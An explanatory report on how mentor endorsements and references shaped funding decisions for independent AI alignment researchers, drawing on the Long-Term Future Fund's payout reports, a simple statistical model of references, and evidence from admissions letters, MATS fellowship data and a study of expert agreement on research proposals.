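# How mentor endorsement affects funding for independent alignment researchers

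## Who funds independent alignment researchers

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, and to keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. Many alignment researchers work for an AI company, a university or a nonprofit research group. Independent researchers have no such employer and support themselves with grants, which often last three to twelve months. When a grant ends, they have to apply again.

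A grantmaker evaluates those applications and decides or recommends which to fund. An established researcher can make this job much easier by writing an endorsement, which is a statement that the applicant, the project, or both are good. An endorsement counts as a reference when it comes from someone the applicant has named or the grantmaker has asked. A sponsor is an established researcher who will vouch for the applicant and usually supervise the work as well.

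Endorsements may be easier to get for researchers who extend a recognised agenda, because the senior people already working on it are obvious people to ask. Someone who proposes a direction that no established researcher is pursuing may have nobody to ask.

The best record of how funders decide whether to support independent alignment researchers comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. The LTFF's remit was the long-term future in general, which in its last years mostly meant risk from AI.

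### What a stipend pays for

A grant to an independent researcher is usually a stipend for living costs, sometimes with money for computing time or travel. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists support for Logan Smith, who received $40,000 every six months for two years. The previous report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $96,000 for a year of Garrett Baker's alignment research and $30,000 for six months of Tamsin Leake's. Some grants were much smaller, such as the $1,500 Joshua Clymer received to rent processors for a first technical safety project. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* includes a fictionalised borderline case of a $6,000 stipend for someone with a full-time industry job who would do the research only at weekends.

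Caleb Parikh, then the director of EA Funds, described fund managers' rule of thumb for grant amounts in an appendix to Bergal and colleagues' report. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the same location and took about 70% of that. A person who could earn $150,000 would therefore start from roughly $105,000. The fund paid requests that were close to this figure. For other requests, the manager considered an adjustment, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The aim was to let people leave industry without a huge sacrifice while deterring those mainly after easy money.

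The researcher has to use that stipend to cover much of what an employer would provide, such as health insurance and an office. They also have no manager. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) advertised for a full-time chair, its managers admitted that they never seemed to have enough time to give grantees regular, detailed feedback. A researcher who needs supervision has to find it elsewhere, which is one reason a mentor matters even after the money arrives.

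### Why these applications are hard to judge

The LTFF sought out people who were starting or changing careers. It asked for evidence of skill, which could be past experience, credentials or just a remarkable application. Many applicants, both good and bad, will have published little.

Waiting for results does not settle the matter quickly either, because the value of published work can remain in dispute. Smith and another grantee, Hoagy Cunningham, published work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for picking out interpretable directions in a language model's internal activity, and this work was highlighted as a success. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, thought the work on this technique, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft of that assessment and strongly disagreed,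 arguing that Anthropic's version was much more valuable and that the independent work had not proved enough to build on. Zhang and colleagues record that Zhang found the objection plausible but was not fully convinced, and lacked the technical expertise to decide.

Sometimes hardly anyone can judge a proposal. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a dense mathematical programme for describing what an aligned agent would be. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated a $100,000 grant for it, had engaged relatively little with its central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them straightforwardly. He recommended the grant anyway. Bergal and colleagues' report cites a decent number of positive references and comments by Kosoy in other discussions that suggested a deep understanding of the alignment problem. Habryka also warned that deferring so much to others made it hard to trust any specific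 prediction about the work's effects.

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 advertisement, its managers disagreed about how good funding independent research is compared with funding established organisations. Even a perfect reference for one applicant would not resolve that broader question.

### What a mentor can vouch for

"I recommend this applicant" can mean several things, and they are worth pulling apart.

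A mentor's endorsement can be a claim about ability, that the researcher thinks clearly, learns fast and finishes things. This can be true even if their current project is poor. Habryka's write-up of a $220,000 grant to the researcher Alexander Turner illustrates this, although the judgement was the grantmaker's own and not a mentor's. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Turner's research, but still ranked the grants to Turner among the best the fund had made in recent years because the work was high-quality within that direction and had produced more insight than expected.

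A mentor can also endorse the project rather than the applicant, by saying that the problem matters and the method might work. The grantmaker is then relying on the mentor's technical judgement, which could be right even if the applicant were the wrong person to carry out the project. For example, when Zhang handled a $17,000 biosecurity grant, an academic in the field gave frank feedback, and Zhang then checked the reasoning with a researcher outside academia. According to Zhang and colleagues, both advisers approved of the approach and, separately, of the applicant's fit for the work. Zhang was still uneasy about having deferred to them so much.

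A mentor can also promise continued supervision. Bergal and colleagues list $32,000 for Quentin Feuillade-Montixi to spend four months on a project under two named mentors, and $45,000 for Max Kaufmann to work for nine months with Owain Evans, an established alignment researcher, and others. Unlike claims about the applicant's ability or project, a promise of supervision changes what happens after the grant is paid. If a mentor overrates an applicant, the grant was worse than it looked from the start, but a grant that was good when it was approved may turn into a bad one if the mentor promises weekly meetings and then disappears.

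Amrita Nair received $5,000 for three months of training on an experiment that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had proposed. When a project originates this way, a senior researcher is already interested in it, whatever anyone thinks of the person doing it.

Completing a fellowship is different from being endorsed by a mentor. A fellowship is a programme of weeks or months in which a participant does research under a mentor. The largest one discussed here is MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, formerly SERI MATS). A grantmaker who sees a completed fellowship on a CV knows that the participant was selected and stayed to the end, but not what the mentor thought of the work.

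The LTFF funded some SERI MATS fellows. Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 to spend six months on research begun during the programme, and a team of four received $167,480 to continue their project from it. The LTFF had also given $316,000 towards SERI MATS itself in June 2022. Nobody can tell from a one-line grant description whether the evaluator relied on the credential, called the mentor or just read the research.

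### The Long-Term Future Fund in figures

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each, according to figures EA Funds gave in August 2026. In 2023, its managers wrote in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that they believed they had recently made more small grants than any other funder with similar aims. About 40% of the fund's money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

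| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16.1% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% |

Bergal and colleagues put acceptance at 37.4% for a slightly longer window, January 2022 to April 2023. The table gives 30.0%, probably because the two counts leave out different applications, such as those still waiting for a decision. Both the 37.4% and the later 19.3% include desk rejections, which are applications the fund turned away without a full evaluation. Without them, the rates are 50.0% and 23.7%.

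An applicant's chances roughly halved between the two payout reports. Tighter funding explains much of the drop. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the same causes, collapsed in November 2022. The LTFF raised its funding bar (the minimum score an application needed to be funded) at the end of that year and several more times in 2023. An application that succeeded in mid-2022 could have failed a year later with the same references.

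These rates also cover everything the fund did, including biosecurity projects, doctoral students, YouTube videos and a forecasting website, so 19.3% is only a rough guide to how an independent alignment researcher would have fared.

### Part-time grantmakers

Most LTFF managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. In 2023, EA Funds had one full-time employee. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal and colleagues name nine managers at that point, five of them temporary guests. If all nine had worked those hours, the fund would have had between one and four hours for each application, minus time spent on meetings, fundraising and reports. By default, one manager investigated each application and the chair then reviewed it. Half of applicants waited more than about four weeks for an answer.

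The Long-Term Future Fund relied, partly by design, on people who spend most of their time doing the kind of work they fund. Parikh, who led the fund in its final years, described this approach in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* and argued that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the reality of technical work and find it hard to build conviction in promising ideas that others overlook. But people who do this work have less time to evaluate proposals. A busy expert can read a proposal in their own speciality quickly and well. For a proposal outside it, they can spend a week learning the area or twenty minutes talking to someone who already knows it, and they probably choose the conversation more often.

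### The closure and what replaced it

Parikh gave several reasons for closing in August 2026. The LTFF had started when few others funded AI safety, but by 2026 other grantmakers were running large programmes for technical research and career changes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Finally, some of the grants that excited Parikh most, including some to individuals, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. These grants took disproportionate time, and Parikh had begun to let the charity's constraints influence which grants to consider. This is a little worrying for independent researchers, who need grants to individuals, although Parikh added that the new fund can still make such grants and that the charity is working on the problem.

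The Long-Term Future Fund's managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining balance for existing applicants and similar projects. The other $0.9 million or so went to start a successor. The managers retired the fund's name because, in Parikh's view, its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team should build its own record.

That successor is the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which has a full-time head. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it accepts applications at any time and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, including to individuals. Most of the managers' share was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka launched in 2026, where donors back projects directly or follow evaluators they trust. Its first round of grants has been decided. Some former LTFF managers also planned to continue part-time at the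 AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which pledged about $2 million to that round.

Other sources of funding predate the closure. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who award a donor's money at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn, pays a panel of evaluators to recommend grants. These evaluators are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served on the 2026 panel, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators had a nominal 30 hours to consider more than 200 applications, or less than nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent more than the allotted time and still felt badly short of it.

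## How the Long-Term Future Fund weighed a mentor's backing

### From application to average score

A principal investigator, the fund manager assigned to an application, weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the application if the average score exceeded its funding bar, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when the Long-Term Future Fund described this procedure in August 2023.

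In principle, a score of zero meant that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant that it would do harm, but managers used the scale differently. One manager with a weak hunch that a grant was slightly harmful would still give it a low positive score, so that a more confident colleague could outvote them. Another would give a negative score and offer to change it if anyone felt strongly. Managers also took less care over applications far from the funding bar, because they were mostly trying to work out whether a grant would clear it.

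Averaging could help an applicant when only one manager admired their mentor. In a December 2020 Q&A, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained that a grant could be approved if a minority of managers were excited about it and the others were not too opposed.

By 2023, the average score for a grant often came from only a few raters. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) invited questions from the public, and the managers gave different answers about how many people rated each grant. One said there were usually two or three raters, with more for large grants and those close to the funding bar. Another said that the vast majority of grants were handled by only one manager and the chair, which was the default. Both could be right if the chair counts as a rater.

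Oliver Habryka said in the 2020 session that the fund's managers had wide networks and could quickly gather good references on people with no established track record. Applicants could probably name references too, although the evidence for this is indirect. Someone the fund rejected in 2019 later publicly listed the application's weaknesses: they had put in little effort, did not need the money, had not yet posted any research, and had no references because they knew few people in the field. They were about to reapply with everything fixed except the references. With so many weaknesses, it is unclear whether the missing references caused the rejection, but the applicant clearly expected references to count.

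It is unclear how often managers contacted referees. They mention references in only some of their write-ups, and a manager who called a referee and learned little had no particular reason to report it.

### Inside view and outside view

The fund's managers called their own judgement of whether a project was promising the inside view. The outside view was evidence they could use without judging the project, such as the applicant's past output. In the September 2023 session, a manager described applications where nobody at the fund believed in the project but the outside view looked good, because the applicant had done useful work before or had endorsements from people who had. Zhang and the other managers gave outside-view evidence different weights, so they could agree about a piece of research and still disagree about an endorsement of it.

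With an endorsement of this kind, the manager trusts the endorser's judgement because of their past research, so the manager must be able to tell whether that research is good. In an unfamiliar area, that may be no easier than judging the proposal.

One manager said in 2023 that the decisions of another funder, Open Philanthropy, played little part in judging a project's merits, although its staff could sometimes supply key facts in fields they knew well, such as biosecurity. Rebecca Kagan, who had already left the fund, remembered more deference. She was replying to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), in which the outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, described the strain of a growing workload. According to Kagan, busy managers relied heavily on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, which made them much more likely to fund people they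 already knew of. She said they found it easy to fund effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community interested in clear thinking) and were less likely to notice promising people from elsewhere.

Habryka and Kagan were describing the same networks, which let managers quickly check an unknown applicant if they had a mutual acquaintance. Kagan gave no figures, and one former manager's recollection cannot establish how many good outsiders the fund missed.

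### A mentee whose project the managers did not like

In August 2023 Zhang described a type of application that was often close to the fund's bar for funding. A late undergraduate or recent graduate of a leading university asks for a stipend for six to twelve months. The applicant's mentor, a fairly prominent researcher in AI safety or biosecurity, is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and some of their advisers are not. The applicant has some evidence of interest and above-average competence, but nothing exceptional.

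Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so it would have succeeded before November 2022 and failed afterwards.

This could happen even if the same mentor said the same thing each time. In a hypothetical case, three managers score the application but differ in how much they trust the mentor.

| | Score without the endorsement | Score with it |
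|---|---|---|
| Manager A, who trusts the mentor | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Manager B, who trusts the mentor a little | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Manager C, who ignores the endorsement | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Average | 1.58 | 2.25 |

The application clears the October 2022 bar of 2.0 only with the endorsement, and it misses the March 2023 bar of 2.5 either way. The endorsement raises the average score by two thirds of a point in both years, but this changes the decision only when the bar is between 1.58 and 2.25. To clear a bar of 2.9, the three scores would have to add up to more than 8.7, and with the endorsement they add up to 6.75. If B and C kept their scores the same, A would have to give more than 4.95 out of 5.

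If only one manager scored the application, A would fund the applicant under all three bars, B only under the lowest, and C under none. The choice of principal investigator would then matter more than the year. Real cases were probably less extreme, because the chair checked decisions, and applications near the bar tended to get more raters.

Zhang's median combines mentees with graduates who wanted to take an introductory course or spend months reading about which catastrophic risks matter most, so it does not isolate the value of having a mentor. If a prominent mentor's enthusiasm had been worth a great deal, one might expect Zhang to have put the mentees in a higher bracket. However, this was a rough aside and should not be given too much weight.

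Zhang would have thought better of such an applicant if they had shown more dedication, a stronger track record or signs of exceptional talent, and worse if there had been evidence of deceit or reckless behaviour. A mentor could presumably supply some of this evidence, for example by explaining why a student with no publications was unusually good. When a mentor offered only enthusiasm for the project, the managers still did not find it compelling.

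The same August 2023 account includes fictional grants, which the managers sorted by the budget the fund would need to make them. Caleb Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and grouped them by budget. Parikh and Zhang then picked some from each group at random, and Zhang altered and blended them. With only $100,000 to spend in six months, the fund would support a "highly-recommended" PhD graduate in theoretical computer science who wanted $55,000 to look for new ways that advanced AI models fail. It would need $5 million to support a recent master's graduate who wanted $75,000 for a nine-month collaboration with a senior researcher, and $10 million to support a junior software engineer who wanted $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable institution. Funding the $10 million group would have required a lower bar than the fund ever had.

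All three applicants had some connection to established people, but their outcomes differed widely. The managers warned that they had left out much of what they would normally know about an applicant's suitability, so these differences cannot be attributed to the connection alone.

### An hour a week from Evan Hubinger

A mentor could also help an application just by agreeing to supervise. In early 2021 the fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research. Shimi had finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had been working since the middle of that year with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who evaluated the application, explained the decision in the fund's *May 2021* (2021).

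Gleave particularly liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, which is roughly the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. But Gleave set a high bar for long-term independent research, because it is hard to be productive in isolation. This case was better than most because Shimi had research experience from the doctorate and could probably make progress with limited oversight. Hubinger was also mentoring Shimi informally for about an hour a week, which Gleave thought would provide accountability and an independent perspective. And Shimi wanted to join an organisation eventually, but had found it hard to get a position during the pandemic.

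An hour a week is about fifty hours over the year. That is not much supervision, but Gleave was comparing it with none.

Hubinger was a guest manager of the fund in that round and took no part in the vote or the final discussion. In the assessment, Gleave treated Hubinger as a source of supervision and did not quote any opinion of Shimi's ability, which was Gleave's main worry. Shimi's work in distributed computing had only six citations, and Shimi's record in alignment was short. Gleave did not know distributed computing well enough to judge the older papers and relied mainly on the recent alignment writing. A frank opinion from Hubinger might have helped Gleave judge Shimi's ability, although there are obvious reasons not to let mentors vote on their mentees' grants.

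At the end of 2021, Shimi received another $17,355 because money was tight. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists Hubinger as the grant's evaluator. Hubinger wrote that the fund was still excited by Shimi's research but did not mention mentoring, so the two may have stopped working together by then.

Gleave had explained the high bar in the December 2020 session, a few months before the first grant. They wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good place for the applicant, and Shimi's difficult job search helped meet that test. Gleave also said they had only seen research taught successfully through some form of apprenticeship, such as a PhD or a place on an experienced team. But most AI safety organisations could grow by only about 10% to 30% a year while mentoring new staff properly. This left more talented people than places, and Gleave saw grants to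 individuals partly as a stopgap until the organisations caught up.

Other managers were keener on independent work. Some worried about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities. Bergal was excited about funding it partly because entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence against a person.

A member of the public objected that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had managed without AI safety mentors. Their example proves that people can succeed without a mentor, but it is poor evidence of how often they do, because nobody counted those who tried and failed.

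Managers still valued mentors in 2023, partly for the applicant's own sake. When asked about junior researchers in AI governance, one manager counted access to good mentors as a plus because it made people less likely to become directionless or depressed. Another doubted that a research group would generally do better than equally impressive individuals applying alone, unless the group offered something specific, such as better mentors.

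### When someone else's confidence decided the matter

Gleave could judge Shimi's recent work by reading it. In some other cases, the manager had doubts about the research, and another researcher's confidence was the deciding factor.

Alexander Turner's first grant, $30,000 in April 2019, is probably the clearest example. Turner was working on impact measures, which score how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that its designers can limit the change. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment, and various other researchers agreed. But some people whose judgement Habryka trusted were excited about it. Habryka wrote that without their endorsement, the fund would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not for as much money.

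Habryka already admired how Turner worked, including studying in public and asking for criticism early. The endorsements mattered because Habryka worried that the grant would draw attention away from better approaches. By September 2020, when the fund gave Turner another $30,000, Habryka had followed the research closely and was substantially more open to it. The endorsements had helped give Turner enough time to produce results that Habryka could judge directly.

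David Reber's grant was much smaller, at $3,273. Reber wanted to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that the researcher Michael Cohen had described in a theoretical paper with colleagues. Hubinger, who evaluated the application, had mixed feelings. The paper's guarantees seemed likely to break down when applied to deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. But Cohen had a record of useful work and seemed quite excited about the project. Hubinger believed that researchers with such a record should have "a sort of tenure" that let them pursue ideas funders did not find compelling. Hubinger applied the same reasoning to Reber, who would be working directly with Cohen. Hubinger also expected Reber to learn a lot from the project, and the low cost helped a little.

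Cohen's reputation did not secure Reber funding for everything. Later in 2021 the fund gave Reber $20,000 to free up time during a PhD, partly to read about AI safety and look for mentors. Hubinger declined to pay for a full release from teaching, because teaching was probably useful experience and the fund was still unsure about Reber's own work.

Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whom the fund had repeatedly supported. Habryka had little information about Eziz and favored the grant almost entirely because he wanted more people to work with Wentworth, whose research he considered some of the most promising in the field. Wentworth's willingness to take on Eziz may also have been evidence about Eziz, but Habryka did not make that argument.

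The fund used similar reasoning when it gave $305,000 to the PIBBSS Fellowship, a new summer programme connecting people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. Hubinger wrote that the main reason was the strong selection of mentors who wanted to take part, but had reservations about the participants, who might not stay in the field afterwards.

The effect of references is harder to isolate when the manager also had other evidence. Logan Strohl received $80,000 to develop a method for helping researchers make progress on confusing questions. Strohl had many highly positive references, but Habryka had also worked with Strohl at workshops and valued some of Strohl's writing. Peter Hartree's former colleagues gave great references for a $60,000 grant, and Hartree had spent several years at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Bergal interviewed Kristaps Zilgalvis and had one positive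 reference from a biosecurity researcher when deciding whether to spend $250,000 on Zilgalvis's undergraduate degree.

All of these people got their grants. The payout reports leave out applicants who had strong references but were rejected, so these cases don't show how much a reference improved an applicant's chances.

### Grants that did not depend on a sponsor

The fund sometimes supported people its managers did not know. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, Hubinger wrote that Marc-Everin Carauleanu was "pretty unknown to all of us" and did not seem to have much of a record in AI safety. Carauleanu asked for $2,491 to write about how humans evolved to care about one another and what that might teach alignment researchers. Hubinger found the idea very exciting on the inside view and thought that choosing it showed good research taste. Hubinger considered evolution important to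 understand because it is the only example we have of a process without human-level intelligence producing something that has it.

Even Carauleanu had some connections. Carauleanu was to work with Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, with whom Hubinger had some experience, and Hubinger spoke to Carauleanu before deciding that both were worth a chance. The bar was also slightly lower because the grant was small.

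The application from Gurkenglas, a pseudonymous applicant, is a clearer example of a manager backing an idea. Gurkenglas asked for $14,125 to spend three months building a tool for understanding neural networks. The tool would find different inputs that produce the same response in an artificial neuron, and use this to identify parts of the network that work together. Gleave considered the approach novel and somewhat speculative, but interesting enough to fund, and to renew if the results were promising. Gleave mentioned no reference or mentor, but the assessment is only a few sentences long, so there may have been one.

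People without sponsors were apparently not limited to small grants like these two, since the 2021 report includes two larger ones. One was $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin to continue independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, supported it mainly because of what McCaslin had produced with two earlier grants. Eth worried that long-term independent researchers could lose touch with a field's real concerns or get too little feedback, and suggested that McCaslin share more unfinished work.

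David Manheim received $80,000 for a group project on the structure of risks from AI. Habryka found the project rather vague but trusted Manheim's judgement, partly because Manheim had spent years discussing ideas in public. When recommending an earlier grant to Manheim, Habryka had written that it would probably not have happened without that public record. Unusually, Habryka had also heard good things about Manheim from people Manheim had mentored.

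Past work could replace a mentor's backing, at least for applicants who had already found a way to fund that work. Fund managers also considered talent separately from the project, and sometimes supported an applicant's career by funding work that did not excite them much. One manager opposed funding people on talent alone, because weak research could put capable newcomers off the whole field.

### The borderline cases of 2023 and 2024

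Zhang's mentee had a mentor and a good degree but little else. Later in 2023, applications near the funding bar looked stronger. That November the fund gave fictionalised descriptions of ten applications it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. The fund mentioned no mentor in any of them, but several of the applicants had a track record. One had two workshop papers and an earlier grant from the fund that had gone fairly well, but was still refused $50,000 for nine months of research that included building lie detectors for language models.

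Most of the nine fictionalised cases that the Long-Term Future Fund published in November 2024 involve people with even stronger records. An applicant who wanted $60,000 to study deception in language models had published in major machine-learning venues. Three people who wanted to share $65,000 to build a test of goal-directedness had written peer-reviewed papers and contributed more than 25,000 test cases to public benchmarks. The fund's managers did not say which of the nine they had accepted.

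Only one of the nine came with a promise of mentoring. The applicant wanted $40,000 to study how coalitions form in AI governance, and respected policy researchers would mentor the project in an academic setting. The applicant had also led technical research teams, produced more than 50 episodes of an interview series and expanded student AI safety groups from 20 members to more than 200.

The managers chose these cases to show donors what extra money would buy, and changed the details to protect applicants, so the cases are weak evidence of a trend. If they are at all typical, though, a 2024 applicant with an enthusiastic mentor and an unremarkable record was competing for the last few grants with people who had already published.

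## What a mentor's reference tells a grantmaker, and when it misleads

For Oliver Habryka, other people's enthusiasm was the deciding factor in Alexander Turner's first grant. In the typical case that Linchuan Zhang described, a prominent mentor's excitement about a student's project influenced the managers much less. Either response could be reasonable, because the weight a reference deserves depends on how much applicants differ and how inaccurate referees tend to be.

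### A reference as a noisy measurement

Suppose a grantmaker scores applications from −5 to +5, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, and reads one that looks like a 1.5. Applications that look like a 1.5 are not all worth 1.5. Call the variance of their true values t². A mentor then gives an opinion that amounts to a score, which equals the true value plus an error. The error averages zero and has variance s². If both quantities follow the normal bell curve, the grantmaker's best estimate moves from 1.5 towards the mentor's score by the fraction

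w = t² / (t² + s²)

If t = s = 1, the weight w is one half. Suppose the grantmaker expected a score of 1.5 and the mentor's opinion amounts to 3.5. The mentor's score is two points higher than expected, so the estimate rises by one point, to 2.5. That would have been above the fund's bar of 2.0 in October 2022, equal to the bar of 2.5 and below the later bar of 2.9.

A more accurate mentor deserves more weight for the same praise. In this table, t is 1 and the mentor's score is always 3.5.

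| Typical size of the mentor's error (s) | Weight (w) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The spread among applicants matters just as much. If the grantmaker can already estimate the applicant's value fairly well from the application, so that t is 0.5 while s stays at 1, the weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate rises only to 1.9. References should therefore matter most for people with short records, whose value is harder to estimate from the application. But a mentor who has known such a person for only two months may also make larger errors.

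### Two referees who know each other

A second referee helps because averaging two referees' scores partly cancels their errors. If each referee's score has error variance s² and the errors have correlation r, the average has error variance s²(1 + r)/2.

With r = 0, the two referees' errors are unrelated, and averaging their scores halves the error variance. If both give 3.5, the estimate in the worked case rises from 1.5 to about 2.83. With r = 0.8, it rises only to about 2.55, barely more than with one referee. Asking more people from the same circle hardly helps, because the error variance of the average can never fall below rs². At r = 0.8, even a thousand referees giving 3.5 would raise the estimate only to about 2.61, which is less than with two independent referees.

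Agreement between colleagues is not a problem when each has separately watched the applicant solve a hard problem. It misleads when they share a mistake, perhaps because one heard about the applicant from the other, or because both learned the same research taste from the same teacher. A grantmaker cannot directly observe how correlated the referees' errors are, but can ask how each referee knows the applicant and whether the two have discussed the application.

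### How well letters predict performance

Universities have long used letters of recommendation, so there is some evidence on how well they work. In a 2014 meta-analysis of research on college and graduate admissions, Nathan Kuncel, Rachael Kochevar and Deniz Ones found that letters correlated positively but weakly with later performance. Letters did add some information, beyond test scores and earlier grades, about who would finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation. That is mildly encouraging for funders of independent researchers, who have to motivate themselves without a manager.

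Newer work is also fairly positive. California Policy Lab's *Letters of Recommendation at UC Berkeley* describes an undergraduate admissions pilot in which letters gave new information about applicants without reducing diversity. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied admissions to economics PhDs from 2013 to 2019. A score built from subjective ratings and features of the letters played a larger part in admission than scores on the GRE, a standardised test. Referees who wrote several letters had more influence and gave more informative evaluations than those who wrote one.

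That last result fits the formula. A grantmaker who has read five references from the same mentor knows what that mentor's ordinary praise sounds like, and may have seen how some of the earlier applicants turned out.

Fixed questions might make references easier to compare. Liu, Minsky and colleagues (2007), in *The Standardized Letter of Recommendation*, examined a form with seven rating scales and found its reliability satisfactory. The scales for knowledge and analytical skills best predicted who was selected as an intern. This doesn't show that the ratings predict later success, and selectors who read the ratings will tend to choose people with high ones.

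### The evidence from MATS

MATS, a mentored fellowship, asks applicants for up to two references and later has mentors rate the fellows it admits. MATS (2026) used these records in an unsigned analysis of its selection process, generated in May 2026.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers about 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 cohort, whose referees an AI system sorted by type. Mentors listed 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation as preferred candidates, compared with 7.2% of the rest. Much of this gap probably comes from the applicants themselves, since those with such a referee have usually spent some time in the field. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage, having such a referee only weakly predicted whether mentors listed them. If a grantmaker used this alone to tell a listed applicant from an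 unlisted one, they would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Performance during the fellowship is a better test. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in the previous cohort, mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, the type of referee explained no additional variation in ratings once the analysis included reviewers' scores of the applications. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for fellows without one. There is no obvious reason for that difference, and with groups this small it may be chance.

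The comparison used only the referee's type, not what the referee wrote. It also covered only people MATS had admitted. Someone who got in without a well-placed referee probably had other strengths, which would narrow the gap.

The other parts of an application were not great predictors either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that education and a coding test, plus reviewers' scores in the two later cohorts, together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. That leaves plenty of room for a referee who has worked with the applicant to add useful information.

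It is less clear how much separate information one mentor can give. MATS mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings in each of four cohorts, compared with about 25% if the four ratings were unrelated. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgement, though good researchers may really be good at all four things. A grantmaker who reads that an applicant is clever, productive, well informed and committed should probably treat this as closer to one piece of evidence than four.

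### How far experts agree about proposals

A mentor may rate a fellow highly even when reviewers find the fellow's research plan weak. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared mentors' ratings of fellows with reviewers' scores of the research plans those fellows wrote. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. Reviewers' scores did not predict later publications, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

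Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured agreement about proposals more directly while building a test of AI models' research judgement. They derived 45 questions, mostly from real projects pitched to Anthropic's research fellows, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals individually, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

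Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, the overall figure was 49%. When a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, researchers from the pair that had discussed the same proposals separately agreed 68% of the time, but this covered only 65 of 353 comparisons.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. These are easy cases, and a grantmaker deciding between applications near the funding bar mostly faces harder ones.

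Agreement rates can roughly indicate the weight w. If two assessors make independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, they will put two random proposals in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(w)/π. A weight of one half, as in the worked case, corresponds to agreement on two thirds of pairs, close to the 68% for confident judgements. Agreement of 53% corresponds to a weight of about 0.09. The weight is probably higher for real applications, because one model wrote all of these proposals and Baig and colleagues filtered them for quality before anyone scored them, so the proposals for a given question may not have differed much.

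The researchers also each had only 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz's panel nominally had slightly less time for each application.

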